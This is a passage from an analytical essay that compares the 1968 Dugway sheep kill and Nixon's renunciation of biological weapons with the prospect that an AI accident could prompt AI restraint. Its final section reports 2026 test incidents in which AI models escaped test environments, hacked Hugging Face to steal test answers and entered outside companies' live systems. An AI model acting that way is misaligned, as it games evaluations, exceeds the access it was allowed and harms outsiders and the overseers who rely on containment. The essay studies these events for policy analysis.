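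The case for chemical weapons was not very strong either. Kissinger thought it "inconceivable" that the United States would rely on them if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Vannoy admitted that existing stocks were inadequate, and the committee estimated that those in Europe would last 6 to 10 days of combat. Nixon kept chemical weapons because they acted quickly enough to be useful on a battlefield, because the Soviet Union was thought to have many more, and because Laird and the Joint Chiefs wanted them. Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, told the council that there was no significant international pressure to get rid of them.

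Among the people deciding policy, the accidents strengthened the case for a safer chemical weapon. The Army was developing "binary" munitions, which hold two relatively harmless chemicals in separate compartments and mix them into nerve agent only after firing, so a leak in a warehouse or on a train would release no nerve agent. The committee expected these weapons in 1974 at the earliest and thought they might ease political as well as technical problems. At the November meeting, DuBridge recommended them to reduce the danger of transport.

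### How much the sheep mattered

Steven Allen doubts that VX killed the sheep, but he thinks their deaths did more than any other public event to bring about Nixon's decision. In *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, Tucker and Mahan (2009) treat the sheep kill as only one of several events that prompted the review. They attribute the outcome to the weapons' low military value and the administration's concern for public relations.

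The declassified record favours Tucker and Mahan. The minutes of 30 October and 18 November don't mention Dugway or the sheep. Minutes are summaries, so someone may have mentioned the accident in passing, but it was clearly not a main subject. Neither Nixon's statement nor the order of 25 November mentions it. The closest reference is in the committee's paper, which lists "incidents relating to testing, transportation, disposal and overseas storage" among the reasons for controversy and later refers to "a series of accidents since early 1968". Skull Valley is the obvious candidate for the first of these accidents. They appear in the paper's background section, but not in any of its arguments for or against an option.

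This silence would make sense if the accident helped to start the review but was not a factor in it afterwards, since officials do not need to discuss why a subject is on the agenda once it is there. But the war in Vietnam, the planned gas shipments and McCarthy's questions also helped to start the review. Nixon's concern with publicity went beyond any one incident. After the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this, which Nixon thought would give "our house liberals something to think about".

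Public pressure as a whole seems to have been necessary for the decision but not sufficient. Scientists had made much the same case against biological weapons in 1966, when there was less pressure, and Johnson did nothing. The comparison is imperfect because by 1969 there was a new president and a new defense secretary, Laird, who was unusually willing to act. The evidence that pressure was not sufficient is stronger. Critics in 1969 directed most of their anger at nerve gas and at the tear gas and herbicides used in Vietnam, but Nixon kept all of these and gave up the weapons his own officials had already decided they could do without.

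Without the sheep kill, Nixon would probably still have renounced biological weapons, perhaps a year or two later. The military arguments did not depend on it, the British would have proposed their treaty anyway, and the government had lacked a clear policy since 1963. The gas shipments and Vietnam would have kept the subject in the news. But the Army's false denials in Utah gave critics good reason to distrust its other assurances, and McCarthy's campaign might have been easier to ignore without those denials. Congress would also have had much less reason to enact the limits on open-air testing.

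### How long the restraint lasted

The United States destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years, with one known lapse. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders.

The British draft became the basis of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its insistence on treating biological and chemical weapons together and signed. The Senate took longer than Nixon had hoped. According to the Office of the Historian, it ratified neither the convention nor the Geneva Protocol during his first term, and the United States became a full party to both only in 1975, under President Ford. The dispute over tear gas and herbicides,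 which the 1969 decision had left open, caused much of the delay over the protocol.

The convention provided no inspectors to check whether countries were complying, a weakness that Spiers's committee had noticed in the British draft. After signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme until it was far larger than the one Nixon had closed. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and continued the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Wampler suggests that Soviet leaders may have doubted that the Americans had stopped, given the exception for defensive research and the CIA's hidden store. Such doubts may have helped them justify the programme, but they do not excuse a breach on this scale.

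So the deadlier accident, at Sverdlovsk, led to less restraint. Soviet officials there could seize medical records and deny responsibility for more than a decade, which the U.S. Army could not do in Utah.

Chemical weapons lasted another generation. The United States had put its nerve agent plants into reserve before Nixon's announcement and had no plans to make more agent until binary weapons were ready. In January 1975 the government had still not decided whether to produce binary weapons, and Elliott and Sonnenfeldt wrote *Chemical Weapons* to brief Kissinger for another meeting on the question. Congress resisted for years, which Mauroni blames on its failure to distinguish chemical from biological weapons. This suggests that Laird's strategy protected the existing stockpile better than it protected plans for new weapons. President Reagan eventually persuaded Congress to pay for binary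 munitions, and production resumed in 1987.

President George H. W. Bush soon cancelled the programme in anticipation of a worldwide ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It requires countries to destroy their stocks and, unlike the treaty on biological weapons, to declare them and admit inspectors. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile on 7 July 2023 at an Army depot in Kentucky, more than 55 years after the sheep died in Skull Valley.

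## The argument that a visible accident could lead to AI restraint

### The argument and who makes it

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that could be built or used. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to prevent something worse. The argument from Dugway to AI connects the two:

1. A warning shot can make the public and politicians take seriously a danger that mainly specialists had worried about.
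2. The sheep kill was a warning shot. It contributed to limits on open-air testing and to the review that ended in the renunciation of biological weapons.
3. AI will probably cause a comparable accident before it causes a catastrophe.
4. AI is similar enough to chemical and biological weapons that governments and companies could respond in a comparable way.
5. Therefore, a visible accident could lead to restraint on AI.

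The conclusion is only that this could happen, which is hard to deny. Anyone deciding whether to count on such an accident needs to know how likely this is, and that depends mostly on the third and fourth premises.

Few people have made this argument about Dugway in particular. The most direct version is in a December 2021 class paper by a student in the lab of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against lethal autonomous weapons. The student described the sheep kill as the most significant in a series of revelations and concluded that Nixon's decision required both pressure from the public and Congress, which made him reconsider the weapons, and a small group of scientists, who persuaded the government that it could do without the biological ones.

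The student discusses the present only in the paper's closing paragraphs, suggesting that campaigners might win a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way. When the student later put the paper online, the introduction extended the lessons to dangerous technologies in general, but the student told a reader that the paper's last part was much less well researched than the rest. That reader had objected that autonomous weapons are obviously useful and seem "cool" to people, while germ weapons seem creepy. The student agreed that biological weapons were less useful and suggested chemical weapons as a closer parallel, because their supporters at least claimed they were useful and countries still eventually banned them.

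Most writers on AI and warning shots use examples other than Dugway, or none. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues generally that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may become discussable only after a concrete incident. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, expects that a significant disruption will probably be needed to break the deadlock over global AI governance. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens a talk on the risks of AI with another weapons test that went wrong, the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which produced a 15-megaton explosion instead of the expected 6.

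Two surveys of technological restraint also omit Dugway. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed dozens of abandoned or delayed technologies, from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) studied six areas in which protesters had opposed a technology or policy, including nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops. Both are relevant to whether AI restraint is possible, but neither is evidence that anyone has found the sheep kill a persuasive precedent.

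### What a warning shot needs

In 2026 a group of writers who want to immediately halt development of more capable general AI systems proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot. They used them to assess possible AI disasters and did not discuss Dugway. The table applies the criteria to the sheep kill.

| Criterion | What it requires | The sheep kill |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Met |
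| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Met: the government could still limit tests and destroy stocks |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met: thousands of dead animals |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly: the sheep fell ill within days, but national attention took almost eleven months |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Met: few Americans had heard of Dugway |
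| Attributed | People believe the technology caused it | Met, though the Army resisted for over a year |
| Backlash | It turns people against the technology instead of encouraging more of it | Partly: officials kept nerve agents and worked on safer ones |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Met: scientists had opposed the weapons since at least 1966 |

The sheep kill fits these criteria well, but that is easier to judge once the outcome is known. Without the Vietnam War and the planned gas shipments, the same accident would still have met most of the criteria and might have changed little.

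The writers were judging whether an event would lead to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. That is a much higher bar than some new rules. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical weapons, the class that had caused the accident. A similar response to an AI accident might leave the most dangerous development untouched, and these writers would presumably count it as a failure.

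They doubted that most of the AI disasters they considered would lead to restraint. If someone used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI had played a part, just as they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. An AI company's records might reveal it, but only if the company had kept them and agreed to share them. Governments might also respond by asking for more AI to develop vaccines and monitor disease. Pictures of armed robots would be frightening, but Ukraine already presents such machines as a way to spare its soldiers, and people elsewhere might want their own armies to have them.

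A cyberattack on essential services looked somewhat more likely to lead to AI restraint. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues and panic buying at petrol stations, and the White House got involved. Disruption visible in daily life seems to have mattered more than technical damage. The sheep kill fits this pattern, as the carcasses attracted far more attention than the Army's hundreds of earlier tests. But cyberattacks are already familiar, and companies can respond to each one by recommending AI for defence.

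The writers concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

### Whether people would respond

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to doubt that an accident would lead to restraint. It argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to react, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then blame human misuse, or say the system had been too stupid to recognise what it was doing, and offer a more capable one as the remedy.

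The site's main historical example is COVID-19. Even the possibility that a laboratory leak had killed millions did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The site also describes the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which mostly had nothing to do with Iraq. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. In a similar but more benign case, a nerve gas scandal helped officials in 1969 to end a biological programme that most of them already considered useless. In both cases, the government's response depended heavily on what influential people had wanted beforehand.

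Elmore (2025) writes in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone," and criticizes the hope that small disasters will win easy support for AI safety.

In *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, Klycheva, James and colleagues examined 21 events related to biosecurity between 1967 and 2026. They divided the path from incident to effective regulation into six stages and found that most cases stopped at the third, where an official body investigates but nothing binding follows. The sheep kill went unusually far on this scale because it led to binding law. But the team assembled the dashboard and risk scores in a weekend, used an AI model to help estimate the scores, and acknowledged that it lacked deep expertise in biosecurity. It is plausible that most alarming events don't lead to binding rules, but the study is too weak to support a numerical estimate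 of how often they do.

The opposing argument is that people react much more strongly when they can blame somebody. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, an online essay, argues that COVID-19 is a poor comparison because most people regarded it as natural. It instead cites the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The accident is not conclusively known to have killed anyone, but about 140,000 people left the area, utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. The essay says AI research would nearly shut down if journalists could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths.

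The sheep kill supports the point about blame, because the sheep belonged to identifiable ranchers who suffered losses, the Army was an obvious culprit, and its false denials made it easier to blame. But the essay is about a disaster that kills millions, and one reader replied that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation while a small one, which is more likely, would not. Dugway and Three Mile Island are both evidence against that reply, because neither killed many people, if any.

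Another reader pointed out that the reaction against nuclear power had little effect on nuclear weapons. By analogy, an AI accident might make it hard for the public to buy powerful chips while leading laboratories continued their work. The essay's author conceded in the discussion that society would probably not handle the problem well even if it tried.

International agreement seems to require more than blame. Governments concluded two treaties on nuclear accidents within about five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. Fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to bring Cold War opponents together. The Three Mile Island accident had harmed no other country and led to no treaty. The sheep kill did not harm another country either, and the Biological Weapons Convention owed more to the British draft than to the sheep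 kill.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Nixon could end the biological programme with an order because the government owned it. Private companies with investors, customers and competitors build the leading AI systems. Maas notes that past cases of one-sided restraint often involved technologies that had a single institutional owner, had no profitable uses during development and were unpopular with the public. He thinks these features are absent or weaker for AI.

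Harrison replies that protesters have beaten powerful commercial interests before. He estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's unofficial moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points, and that of Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power by 10 to 30. These are personal judgements based on a few hours of research per case, and Harrison has himself joined AI protests, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the moratorium and the German withdrawal did happen, and they are better evidence about commercial technologies than anything at Dugway. Harrison also accepts that companies with billions invested are probably less sensitive to criticism than the universities whose geoengineering experiments protesters helped to stop.

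A harder objection to answer is that AI is seen as more valuable than biological weapons were. Nixon's advisers had mostly decided that biological weapons were of little use, whereas AI has high military value and enormous civilian value. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onward and concluded that military value is the most important influence on whether states want restrictions.

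One response draws on Maas's observation that once a government has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked. This may apply to biological weapons, since some officials in 1969 believed tests had shown that they could be controlled. Another is the student's point about chemical weapons, but banning those took another 24 years and the end of the Cold War. A more practical response comes from Scharre and Lamberth, who consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think states might agree to restrict particular uses, especially if the rule is simple and clear. Dugway is a better precedent for that approach than for a general halt, because Congress restricted a kind of test and Nixon gave up a kind of weapon.

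The United States also had a substitute for biological weapons. Nixon told an aide that the country would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Substitutes have also helped to restrain commercial products. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits on ozone-damaging gases after it developed profitable alternatives. General-purpose AI has no comparable substitute. Narrower systems might replace it for some tasks, but a company would not consider them equivalent if it believed that more general systems would be far more valuable.

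Rivalry is often the main objection to restraint on AI, and on this point the Dugway precedent is more encouraging. Tucker and Mahan write that the Soviet Union, like the United States, had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. Nixon gave up the American weapons before any treaty required it. Harrison adds that Sweden dropped its nuclear weapons programme by 1968 and Kazakhstan surrendered the nuclear arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union. But Nixon thought he was giving up very little, and the Soviet programme secretly grew after his decision. His example shows that a country can stop while its rival continues if it no longer thinks the race is worth winning, a view most governments do not hold about AI.

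Finally, VX left traces on land that the Army did not control. After an AI accident, the evidence may be mainly records on a company's own computers. Those records can be much more informative than a trace of nerve agent, because they may show every step the system took, but outsiders can see them only if the company shares them or a government forces it to.

### The test incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test the argument. In July the public learned that a group of OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

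Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported that models had entered the live systems of three organisations. Its staff had given Claude a standard hacking exercise, in which the model must break into another machine on a fictional network and find hidden information. They had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake at an outside testing firm had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that restrict hacking in the released versions.

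Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, though this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own by 9 September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

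These incidents arguably resemble the sheep kill. In most of them, an organisation was deliberately testing something dangerous and trusted a barrier to contain it, but the barrier failed and the test affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The main difference is that the wind carried the VX, whereas the models chose their actions. Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

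The companies were also more open than the Army had been. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to its records and staff. OpenAI was slower to give details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the hack. However, the company called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to publish a technical report.

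There are signs of restraint. At a security conference in August, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI millions* (2026). The company also had commercial reasons for caution, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its legal responsibility for the hack was unclear. Other reactions were what sceptics of warning shots would expect. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the hack implied.

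The clearest act of restraint came from Anthropic, which delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that no incident had prompted it, so the delay cannot simply be credited to these incidents. They may still have made such a decision easier to explain to staff and investors, but there is no direct evidence of that, and his statement counts against it.

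Governments have moved more slowly. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it has an exemption for research. If they are right, the Commission lacks the kind of power over testing that Congress created in section 409.

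It is too early to say that the incidents have failed as warning shots. By early December they had been public for less than five months, whereas section 409 became law twenty months after the sheep died.
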